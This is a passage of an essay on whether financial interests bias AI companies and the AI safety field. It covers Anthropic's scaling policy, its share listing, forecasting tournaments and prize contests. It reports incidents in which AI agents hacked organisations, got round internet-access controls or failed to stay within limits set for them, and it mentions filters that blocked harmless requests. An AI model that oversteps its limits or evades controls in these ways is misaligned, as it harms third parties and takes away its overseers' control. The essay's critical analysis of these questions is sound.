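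Nearly $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's sales at the same rate. Anthropic can pay, because it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing. But the plan makes sense only if sales keep growing quickly, and sales depend on new models. If a company in this position concluded that it should stop for two years, acting on that conclusion would be very expensive.

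Its staff also have a financial stake. According to WGCU, the seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering. At the offer price, those shares were worth about $1.9 billion. Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, and most existing shareholders must keep at least part of their shares for up to 180 days. A safety researcher who owned $5 million of shares and sold a tenth would lose $900,000 if she then reported a problem that took 20 percent off the share price.

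She might report it anyway. She might also run the test once more to make sure, like the man with the bathroom scale.

### The pledge to pause

One charge against Anthropic is that money has made it loosen its promises. The best test case is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the words quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

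Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. The company now publishes safety goals that it doesn't promise to meet and regular reports on the risks of its models. It recommends a stricter list of safeguards for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The company had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were unlikely to make other companies follow. And one company might not be able to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had said that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

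Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, led the rewrite and gives a franker account of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, and thought some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to declare that the models lacked the dangerous abilities.

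Karnofsky describes the conflict of interest unusually well for somebody who has one. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but the medical device consultant didn't think his own calls were unreasonable either until he reread his work ten years later.

Karnofsky's remedy is to let staff call a model dangerous without forcing the company to stop, which he thinks will make it easier for them to be honest. He is probably right, but the purpose of honesty under the old policy was to make the company stop if it had to. Anthropic could instead have kept the commitment to pause and let an outsider decide when a model had crossed the danger threshold. Version 3.0 provides for outsiders to review some of the risk reports, but a bad review doesn't oblige the company to pause.

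Karnofsky's stronger argument is about what he calls the grey zone. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of a model helping to make weapons was low. Nine months later, after a great deal of work, it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Karnofsky thinks that a company that stopped then would convince nobody and would seem to be raising a false alarm.

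He may well be right about how people would react. But when the evidence is unclear, somebody has to decide which side to err on, and an interest in the outcome can do the most harm in that decision. A company that couldn't show its next model was safe enough was supposed to wait under the old policy, but the new one allows it to explain the problem and carry on.

### Whether it was a promise

The policy had always allowed for revisions. In 2023 Karnofsky also helped METR develop the idea of such policies, and METR's version included an escape clause for a company whose rivals were rushing ahead. So he has some grounds for saying he never meant to commit anyone to pausing alone.

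Other people at Anthropic seem to have been less careful. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. He said Karnofsky was an exception and had been clear and consistent with him. Another critic said people had chosen careers because of the promise. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression, but was surprised at how rarely anyone could say who had promised what.

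A third commenter was astonished that people could write so much about the decision without mentioning money. Amodei would become a billionaire when the company went public, and so would Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president.

The timing fits the critics' account, since Anthropic dropped the pledge when it expected to face the hard thresholds fairly soon, and nine months before it sold shares. It also fits Karnofsky's account. He says he had been pushing for the change for a year, and a company that realises it won't keep a promise ought to say so before the promise falls due.

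A record of changes over several years would be more useful than one date. Critics had already complained in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, when Claude Opus 4 came out in 2025. Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". Someone could list every change since 2023 and ask a person outside the dispute whether each one tightened or loosened the requirements. If financial interest drove the changes, most of those that affected the company's sales should have loosened them. Version 3.0 would include changes of both kinds, because it also required the risk reports to cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

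Karnofsky believes the old policy made Anthropic much better at stopping people from tricking its models into helping with weapons. This took work from many teams, and it annoyed customers when the filters blocked harmless requests. He thinks the policy worked because missing a public goal would have been embarrassing, and that the prospect of embarrassment will still motivate the company without the threat of a pause. He compares the goals to those of a 5K runner, who does better by chasing a personal record than a world record. Over the next few years, outsiders can check this by seeing which of its published goals Anthropic meets, provided it doesn't replace the hard ones first.

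### Whether the warnings are a way to win regulation

David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting startups. In the alleged scheme, Anthropic would frighten lawmakers into requiring tests and paperwork that it already does, and smaller rivals would have to pay for them from scratch.

Part of this is openly Anthropic's plan. Karnofsky writes that a law is much easier to pass if it requires what AI companies already do, and he hopes that voluntary practices will become compulsory. Anthropic counts it as a success that its policy helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a law requiring sprinklers can benefit a restaurant that already has them and still make diners safer. Whether this is regulatory capture depends on whether the rules reduce the danger and on who has to pay.

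On the second point, Sacks's case looks fairly weak. California's law, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which hardly any startup has. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complained instead that the rules the big AI firms want amount to self-regulation. If he is right, the companies aren't using regulation to crush their rivals, though they may be using mild rules to avoid stricter ones.

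Warnings can also cost a company money. Advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, and a company's public warnings about its own products help the plaintiffs' case. Amodei was also writing about the risks before anyone had a chatbot business to protect. In 2016 he was one of the lead writers of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. As with Yudkowsky's salary, the money came too late to explain why Amodei first held the view, though it could still affect how he expresses it now.

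The charge fits Amodei's recent proposal better. In September 2026 he urged the whole industry to slow down, and wrote that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus made clear that the company wouldn't slow down alone. A rule that slows everyone equally hurts the leading companies least, though it could still be an excellent rule.

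The prospectus gives some support to both charges. CBS News counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, and the professor David Hsu said the company was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI". Yet Mowshowitz, who read it closely, thought it played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning extinction only briefly so as to sound like a normal company. The page count is weak evidence, because companies that sell shares have to disclose their risks, and investors who lose money will find it harder to sue over a risk that was disclosed.

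A company could exaggerate the dangers of AI in general while understating those of its own current model, and it would gain most by doing both. So its warnings about AI in general are weaker evidence of honesty than how it responds when one of its own models misbehaves.

### Acts that cost something

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Six days later it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model.

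The pause shows that OpenAI will accept a short delay after a public embarrassment. It kept selling its existing models throughout, so it lost time but not revenue. The episode does not show what OpenAI would do about a danger that nobody outside the company had noticed.

Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities that August and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It did this six months after dropping its pledge, which gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company can act carefully without binding itself. But this was a partial pause after an incident, which is much easier than the long pause the old policy might have required.

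OpenAI's September pause was more serious. An agent in training had got round the controls on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI set no end date, which made its losses harder to predict. But it decides for itself when the new safeguards are good enough to start again.

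The same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits that people set for it, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Giving up a finished product is better evidence than a pause that a company puts safety first, especially when its main rival is about to raise a large sum. But a company also has a commercial reason to shelve a model that ignores its instructions, because customers don't want one. If a company that cared only about profit would have shelved such a model 60 percent of the time, and one that put safety first would have done so 95 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6.

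A company would give stronger evidence by holding back a model that worked perfectly for its customers but endangered other people. OpenAI came closer to this in September, when it limited GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Some customers would surely have paid for those abilities, but OpenAI would also have faced serious blame if one of those customers had attacked a hospital.

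Altman has also put off OpenAI's share listing, calling one this year "ill-advised" amid worries about safety, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). OpenAI gave up little by waiting if investors would have been nervous anyway.

The companies also published some of their own failures. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly set-up tests, going back to April, and it reported a fourth case in September. Because the reports embarrassed a company that sells itself as the careful one, they are good evidence that Anthropic will admit to some failures. Outsiders can't tell how many others there were, and the organisations might have discovered the break-ins themselves. Hugging Face, for example, announced the July attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably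 responsible.

The break-ins are also rare outside evidence about the third premise. If Anthropic were much more careful than OpenAI, people might expect its models to have broken into fewer places. Comparing the number of incidents isn't fair, though, because a company that looks harder for failures will find more of them.

Employees can also lose money by acting on their concerns. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as The State of AI reported. He insisted this wasn't a marketing stunt, and he left before his shares vested, according to NDTV. Giving up that money shows that he was sincere, but not that he was right. The many colleagues who stayed may be just as sincere, though they have a financial incentive to stay.

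### Donations to the people who check

Some of the money the companies make goes to groups that judge them. Anthropic's founders' pledges to charity were worth about $150 billion at the listing, if their shares kept pace with the company's value. One percent of that is $1.5 billion, more than the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

A pledge to give the money away weakens a founder's selfish motive to want the shares to rise. But a founder who plans to spend $20 billion on malaria and AI safety also has an unselfish motive to want this, which may be harder to resist because it feels respectable.

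These donations could favour some safety groups over others, as drug companies favoured some heart researchers. Few Anthropic employees will think their employer should shut down, so their money will probably go to groups that test models and suggest improvements, while groups that want Anthropic to stop will have to find donors elsewhere.

One effective altruist made predictions in 2026 that could test this worry. If it is right, within five years Anthropic shares should supply more than 40 percent of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that have called for binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. The worry is wrong if most of the money comes from outside the industry and the groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic. The writer had no figure for the current share, so someone would have to work that out first.

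The prediction may not hold, because Anthropic's thousands of employees don't all agree, and some may enjoy funding its critics, as some drug company employees do. Governments and older foundations are also spending more on AI safety. METR refuses such donations, which protects it from this problem but leaves more money for less strict groups.

### Joining the company and saying why

Joe Carlsmith, whose report for Open Philanthropy had put the risk of catastrophe at roughly 5 percent, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. Explaining the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology such companies were building had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He didn't think Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for preventing this, and he thought no private company should be in a position to impose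 such a risk.

This is a better way to take a job under a conflict of interest than keeping quiet. Carlsmith didn't ask readers to trust Anthropic's virtue, and his estimate of the danger had gone up since his report, although a lower one would have made the job easier to defend. A high estimate does, however, make the work of shaping Claude seem more important. He also put his views on record, so if he says in five years that Anthropic's plan is adequate, readers can ask whether anything other than his salary explains the change.

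Acknowledging possible bias can't show that someone was right to join an AI company. Students in the bargaining experiments were biased even though they knew about bias, and a thoughtful person can write down every objection to a job he has already decided to take.

Karnofsky's essay has a similar strength. He agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies", which is awkward for him to say because he works for one. A commenter wished he hadn't left it until two-thirds of the way through a very long post.

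### A company that gains if the risk is low

Mechanize, the startup whose founders attacked MIRI's theory, has a simpler interest than Anthropic because it gains if people think AI is safe. If its founders had a 95 percent chance of publishing an essay against the case for doom when that case is weak, and an 80 percent chance when it is strong, then the essay's existence favours the case being weak by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. A reader should more or less ignore the fact that they published it and look at the arguments.

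One of the main arguments for building AI is that people make technology safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Barnett and colleagues give cars and planes as examples. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail with superintelligence, because the first one that wants to kill everybody will succeed. Barnett and his co-founders answer that AI won't jump from helpless to all-powerful. They expect a long period in which AI, like Microsoft, can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world, and they think developers can use that time to learn.

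This view is convenient for people who want to build AI faster, much as the careful developer's argument is convenient for Anthropic. It is also quite plausible. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were powerful enough to do damage but not to prevent people from investigating them, which is the kind of intermediate stage the founders describe. It is less encouraging that an agent got round OpenAI's controls in September, after the company had strengthened them in August. Developers also need time between models to learn from mistakes, and they will have less of it if Mechanize succeeds in speeding up AI.

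Their claim that today's models misbehave in human rather than alien ways is less reassuring than it sounds. One reader of the essay pointed out that people's goals differ too, and that a single superintelligent human could also be a disaster.

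## Safeguards that invite criticism and score forecasts

People in AI safety know that outsiders suspect them of bias, and some of their organisations have tried to make their mistakes easier to find. These organisations publish their reasons, pay people to criticise their conclusions, and make forecasts that others can score later.

### Publishing the reasons

Reviewers can miss the bias when an analyst shades many numbers slightly, because each choice looks reasonable on its own. Open Philanthropy's remedy was *reasoning transparency*, which means writing so that readers can work out how far a report should change their minds. In a guide for the organisation, Muehlhauser recommended that a report open with a summary linked to the details, then show which considerations matter most, how confident the writer is in each major claim and what supports it. The support can be as weak as a vague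 impression from conversations, as long as the writer says so. In a report on insomnia, he introduced one claim with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)".

If the medical device consultant had written like this, his reviewers would have known which figures were guesses and could have lowered them to see whether the device still looked worth buying.

The method works less well on assumptions the writer starts with. Muehlhauser wrote in his report on consciousness that he had held its four key assumptions before he began and was more convinced of them when he finished. He said this could be because the arguments were good, or because he was about as prone to confirmation bias as nearly everyone else. Readers can adjust for possible bias, but they have to guess by how much.

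Explaining everything also takes a lot of time. Muehlhauser's most extreme example of good practice, GiveWell's review of a bed net charity, had 125 endnotes, and he didn't think most analysts should go that far. Open Philanthropy had already stopped writing in detail about every grant. In *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that two blog posts about AI risk had taken more than 70 hours of his time and still gave only a broad outline of the organisation's thinking. He also worried that people would misinterpret what the organisation published, since some already saw work on AI risk as alarmist.

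Two of the changes Karnofsky described make it harder for outsiders to catch a bias. Staff used to write one document to recommend a grant internally and explain it to the public. Later, other employees wrote a separate public version, so outsiders no longer saw the document on which the organisation had based its decision. Karnofsky also said that general readers offered few helpful criticisms, and that Open Philanthropy relied on the communities that knew its subjects best for most of its critical feedback. This is efficient, but in AI safety many people in those communities wanted grants from Open Philanthropy.

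Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review its long AI reports before publishing them. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report was Nate Soares of MIRI, who could be expected to find its 5 percent estimate too low. Asking an opponent is much better than asking a colleague, but the author still decides what to do with the comments. Yudkowsky published a long attack on Cotra's report on AI timelines, which he believes had roughly no effect on Open Philanthropy.

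Critics have more success when they point out definite mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, runs a regular survey of experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In one question, panellists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, and the institute reported it as though experts saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. This confused an expected share of panellists with a probability, which is like treating a party's expected share of the vote as its chance of winning.

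Readers noticed the mistake, and one of them reported in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) that the institute had corrected its wording. According to a summary of *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute maintained that the major findings were unaffected. Nobody could have made the correction if the institute had published the 23 percent figure without the question.

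### Prizes for criticism

Researchers who hope for a grant have a reason not to annoy the funder, but a prize for criticism gives them a reason to speak up. In 2022, effective altruists held a general contest for criticism of their movement. The same year, the Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation, announced a competition for people who could challenge its basic assumptions about AI. Open Philanthropy (2022) praised this openness to criticism as good for the field.

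The Future Fund closed when Bankman-Fried's companies collapsed that November, while people were still writing entries for its competition. Open Philanthropy (2023) called its AI Worldviews Contest the "spiritual successor" to that competition and hoped its much smaller prizes would encourage those writers to publish their work anyway.

Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), who announced the contest, asked for essays on two questions. What is the probability that somebody will develop artificial general intelligence by 2043? And if somebody develops it by 2070, what is the probability that people will lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe? Entrants sent in 135 essays. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed six winners, who shared $225,000:

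- *Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow* ($50,000) argued from interest rates that financial markets don't expect such AI within 30 years.
- *Quintin Pope* ($50,000) denied that human evolution is evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly outrun whatever had kept it safe.
- *David Wheaton* ($37,500) put the chance that AI will by default only pretend to share its developers' goals below 1 percent.
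- *Zach Freitas-Groff* ($37,500) estimated the risk of an AI takeover from reference classes, meaning groups of broadly similar events.
- *Michael Cohen* ($25,000) argued that AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe.
- *Alex Bates* ($25,000) examined how uncertainty about each step towards catastrophe affects the final estimate.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament whose results it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

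As part of his wider case against the funder, Yudkowsky complained that all the money had gone to people arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. He compared the winning essays to telling a dictator that the country needs two of him, a criticism the dictator would welcome. He thought anyone could have predicted the result from how such organisations behave.

He is right about the direction. One of the six essays argued for longer timelines, and the other five were about risk. Schukraft, who ran the contest, agreed that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were.

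It is less clear that the judges wanted to hear scepticism. Open Philanthropy's AI staff had jobs because the organisation considered AI dangerous, so an essay that put the probability of a major danger below 1 percent did not flatter them. But rewarding sceptics could make the funder look sensible to outsiders who found the whole subject silly. Either explanation is easy to invent after the winners are known, and a critic could also have alleged flattery if only alarming essays had won.

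Schukraft said the winners disagreed with the judges because the judges wanted the best challenges to their views. This explanation is incomplete, because people could also challenge Open Philanthropy's views by being more worried. Marius Hobbhahn entered an essay on why Cotra's model should give shorter timelines, and it didn't win. But by 2023 many of the people working on AI at Open Philanthropy already took short timelines and high risk seriously. They would have heard most of the alarming arguments before, and the contest was meant to find new ones.

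The mix of entries also matters. If half the good essays had been sceptical, judges who didn't care about direction would have picked six sceptical winners about once in 64 tries. If nine-tenths had been sceptical, the same result would have come up more than half the time. Someone could settle much of this by sorting the 135 entries by direction and quality without looking at which ones won.

A plainer failure of the contest was that outsiders couldn't tell what Open Philanthropy had learned. Asked about this, Schukraft said that the essays hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton". Some essays had won even though the judges rejected their conclusions, because a clear argument is easier to answer, but he didn't say which ones. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that readers therefore didn't know which points the judges had found useful, and he expected most of the effort to go to waste.

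Mowshowitz had already written a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates but hadn't thought to enter it. Matthew Barnett, later a founder of Mechanize, liked that the essay tried to make precise predictions but doubted a central one. Halperin and his co-authors expected interest rates to rise if investors saw powerful AI coming. Barnett thought fear of missing out on extreme wealth might instead make investors rush to lend and invest, pushing rates down.

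Readers also argued about how Bates had combined people's estimates. If one person puts a risk at 1 percent and another at 50 percent, the ordinary average is 25.5 percent. Bates instead used the geometric mean of the odds (here 1 to 99 and 1 to 1), which gives about 9 percent. One reader wanted the ordinary average, which would have made Bates's main result 9.7 percent. Another replied that the geometric mean of the odds had worked best in tests on real forecasts, and that Bates's bigger mistake was to treat the steps towards catastrophe as independent.

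These readers were unpaid, and some of their objections look as useful as the essays. A future contest could pay for the best reply to each winning essay, and the judges could publish their probabilities before and after reading the entries.

### A tournament that changed few minds

People mostly discuss AI risk with people who agree with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament addressed this by having people with different backgrounds debate their forecasts. It recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate or disease, or in long-run risks generally. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of their own kind. The institute then merged each group of superforecasters with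 a group of specialists for another round of debate. It promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI specialist put it at about 3 percent. Four months of discussion between the two groups barely changed these estimates, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

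Participants later suggested reasons. The two sides were tired after months of work by the time they met, and the institute didn't require them to post in that round. One participant didn't think he had ever changed his mind in a comment thread, and wished the two sides had talked on calls. Another wondered whether strong teams had encouraged people to hold on to their views.

The specialists weren't a random sample either. About 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the specialists also dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that specialists who spent months on such a strange project might be unusually open to strange ideas, including AI catastrophe. Recruitment may therefore explain part of the gap, but it isn't evidence that either side is right.

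Another result should make everyone more cautious about tiny probabilities. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording would have affected tournament participants less, since most specialists had already considered the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even if the effect on them was a thousand times smaller, the wording could still have changed their answers by a factor of a thousand, while the median answers of specialists and superforecasters differed by a factor of only about eight.

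### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven specialists who were worried about AI. Both groups read background material, debated online and talked on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

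The worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 percent to 20, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12. Even some of that movement had little to do with the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said it was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem.

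Much of the work went into finding *cruxes*, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's minds. The institute's report gives figures for a fairly good one. A sceptic starts at 1 percent and sees a 20 percent chance that some alarming event will happen. If it happens, the sceptic will go up to 3.37 percent, and otherwise down to 0.41. The average has to come back to the starting point,

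(0.2 × 3.37) + (0.8 × 0.41) ≈ 1 percent,

because someone who expected to end up more worried on average should be more worried already. But even after the alarming event, this sceptic is nowhere near 25 percent.

The best crux the two groups shared was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of danger would change their views. They said this three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it would be worth asking them again.

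The groups disagreed less about the distant future. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic saw a 30 percent chance of a severe outcome from AI, such as extinction or a collapse in human wellbeing, and the median worried participant saw a 40 percent chance. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the world by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

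Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. The institute thought this was probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal new information. That is sensible, provided they don't count several colleagues who read the same report as separate pieces of evidence.

### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concludes that both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

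| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Dividing the specialists' figure by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the results gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the specialists' favour, which would be strong evidence if the rows were four separate tests. But all four depended on AI models improving faster than people expected, and if they amount to a single test, the ratio is between 2 and 4.

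The specialists did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median specialist had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with predictions of 0.60 million from the specialists and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Someone who always expects technology to advance quickly would have done well on the first table without special knowledge of AI.

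Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. They easily beat a sample of the public, but individually they didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

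Other studies suggest that superforecasters have a particular weakness in forecasting AI. Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy, collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress more than any other group in his experiment. AI researchers' forecasts were also too low at first but had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters' had not. The crowd on Metaculus was among the best calibrated.

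In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* similarly concluded that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. The median expert on the institute's panel had predicted that the best AI model would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader objected that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

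A later survey gave a similar result on a different measure. In April and May 2026 the panel predicted the length of the longest programming task that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

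However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another survey in which most forecasts were fairly close. The median forecast for a very hard set of maths problems was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. The forecasters did underestimate AI performance on a test of hacking skill by 20 percentage points.

### AI 2027 marks its own work

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, contains many specific predictions, and the group checked those for 2025 in early 2026. Most forecasters who publish a vivid story about the future don't grade it afterwards. Grading its predictions makes it harder for the group to remember only its successes.

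The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at roughly 65 percent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. A pace of 1 would mean that AI had progressed exactly as fast as in the scenario. For example, if the scenario had a test score rising from 40 to 80 percent during the year, and the real score rose from 40 to 66, the pace would be 26 ÷ 40 = 0.65.

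The total depends on how the graders combine the parts. Averaging by category gave between 58 and 66 percent, depending on the method. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75 percent, and the median prediction was 84 percent. The group published all of these figures and chose a low one as its headline, which counts in its favour. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calculates that at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expected further delays because computing power and research staff would grow more slowly.

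Some predictions are hard to grade even for someone with no stake in the answer. One was about how much AI speeds up AI research. By the time it graded this prediction, the AI Futures Project had decided that it had overestimated the speed-up from the start. Its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its old one for early 2025, so progress looked far behind the scenario even though the speed-up had grown. The group thought this was arguably too harsh. AI companies' revenue, by contrast, was ahead of the scenario.

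Critics were more concerned about the model behind the dates. One complained that the forecasters had extrapolated from METR's measurements while mostly ignoring METR's own warnings about them. Small differences in the assumed doubling time change such a forecast a lot. Going from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take a working month requires about 7.4 doublings in task length, which would take two and a half years at one doubling every four months, but more than four years at one every seven months.

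FutureSearch (2025), which helped produce the timelines forecast, had predicted that AI able to outdo the best human programmers would take about three times longer than the other forecasters expected. Another critic noted that in the newer model that replaced the original, the dates by which superintelligence was 10 percent and 90 percent likely were more than a century apart for the two main forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The critic thought a title like *AI 2027–2047* would have been more honest, though even that would have understated their uncertainty. Lifland's group had always described the scenario as one plausible future rather than a confident prediction, but most people will remember the title better than that caveat.

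The grading can't settle this dispute. It shows that AI in 2025 progressed more slowly than the scenario predicted but in the same direction. The more dramatic claims, about AI taking over AI research and then escaping control, concern later events and can't be graded yet.

### Near questions and chosen judges

The tournament's organisers hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views on extinction to trust, but so far it hasn't. Participants who did well on the 38 questions were about as worried about long-term risks as those who did badly, and all of the correlations were close to zero.

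Skill at forecasting may still be relevant to judging the risk of catastrophe, because luck affects short-run scores and can hide a real connection. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and worry about catastrophe would show up as only 0.2. More questions will have answers in 2030, which should reduce the effect of luck. But those questions will still be about events that people survive and can check, and someone may be good at predicting test scores without knowing whether a superintelligence would want to kill people.

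A second difficulty is the funder's role in both projects. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Rules* name it as the contest's promoter, sponsor and administrator, and its employees judged the entries. It also paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff helped find the worried participants. If they recommended people whose views they found sensible, the worried group's starting estimate of 25 percent partly reflects the staff's judgement.

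Open Philanthropy deserves some credit. It hadn't funded the 2022 tournament specifically, and it disclosed that it had since recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research. It then gave the institute a prize for results that suggested Open Philanthropy's worries were exaggerated. A funder that wanted only agreement would have had little reason to do that. But critics could still win the next contest only by persuading the organisation their essays criticised.

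## Safeguards that separate money from judgement

Prizes and scored forecasts help people notice a biased conclusion after someone has reached it. An organisation can also try to weaken the interest that produces the bias. The easiest way is to disclose the interest and leave readers to account for it, and the most demanding is to give outsiders access to check the organisation's work.

### Disclosing the interest

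Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. In theory, a customer who learns that her financial adviser earns a commission on a fund will take his praise of it less seriously. But this protects her only if she discounts his advice enough and he doesn't praise the fund more strongly to compensate.

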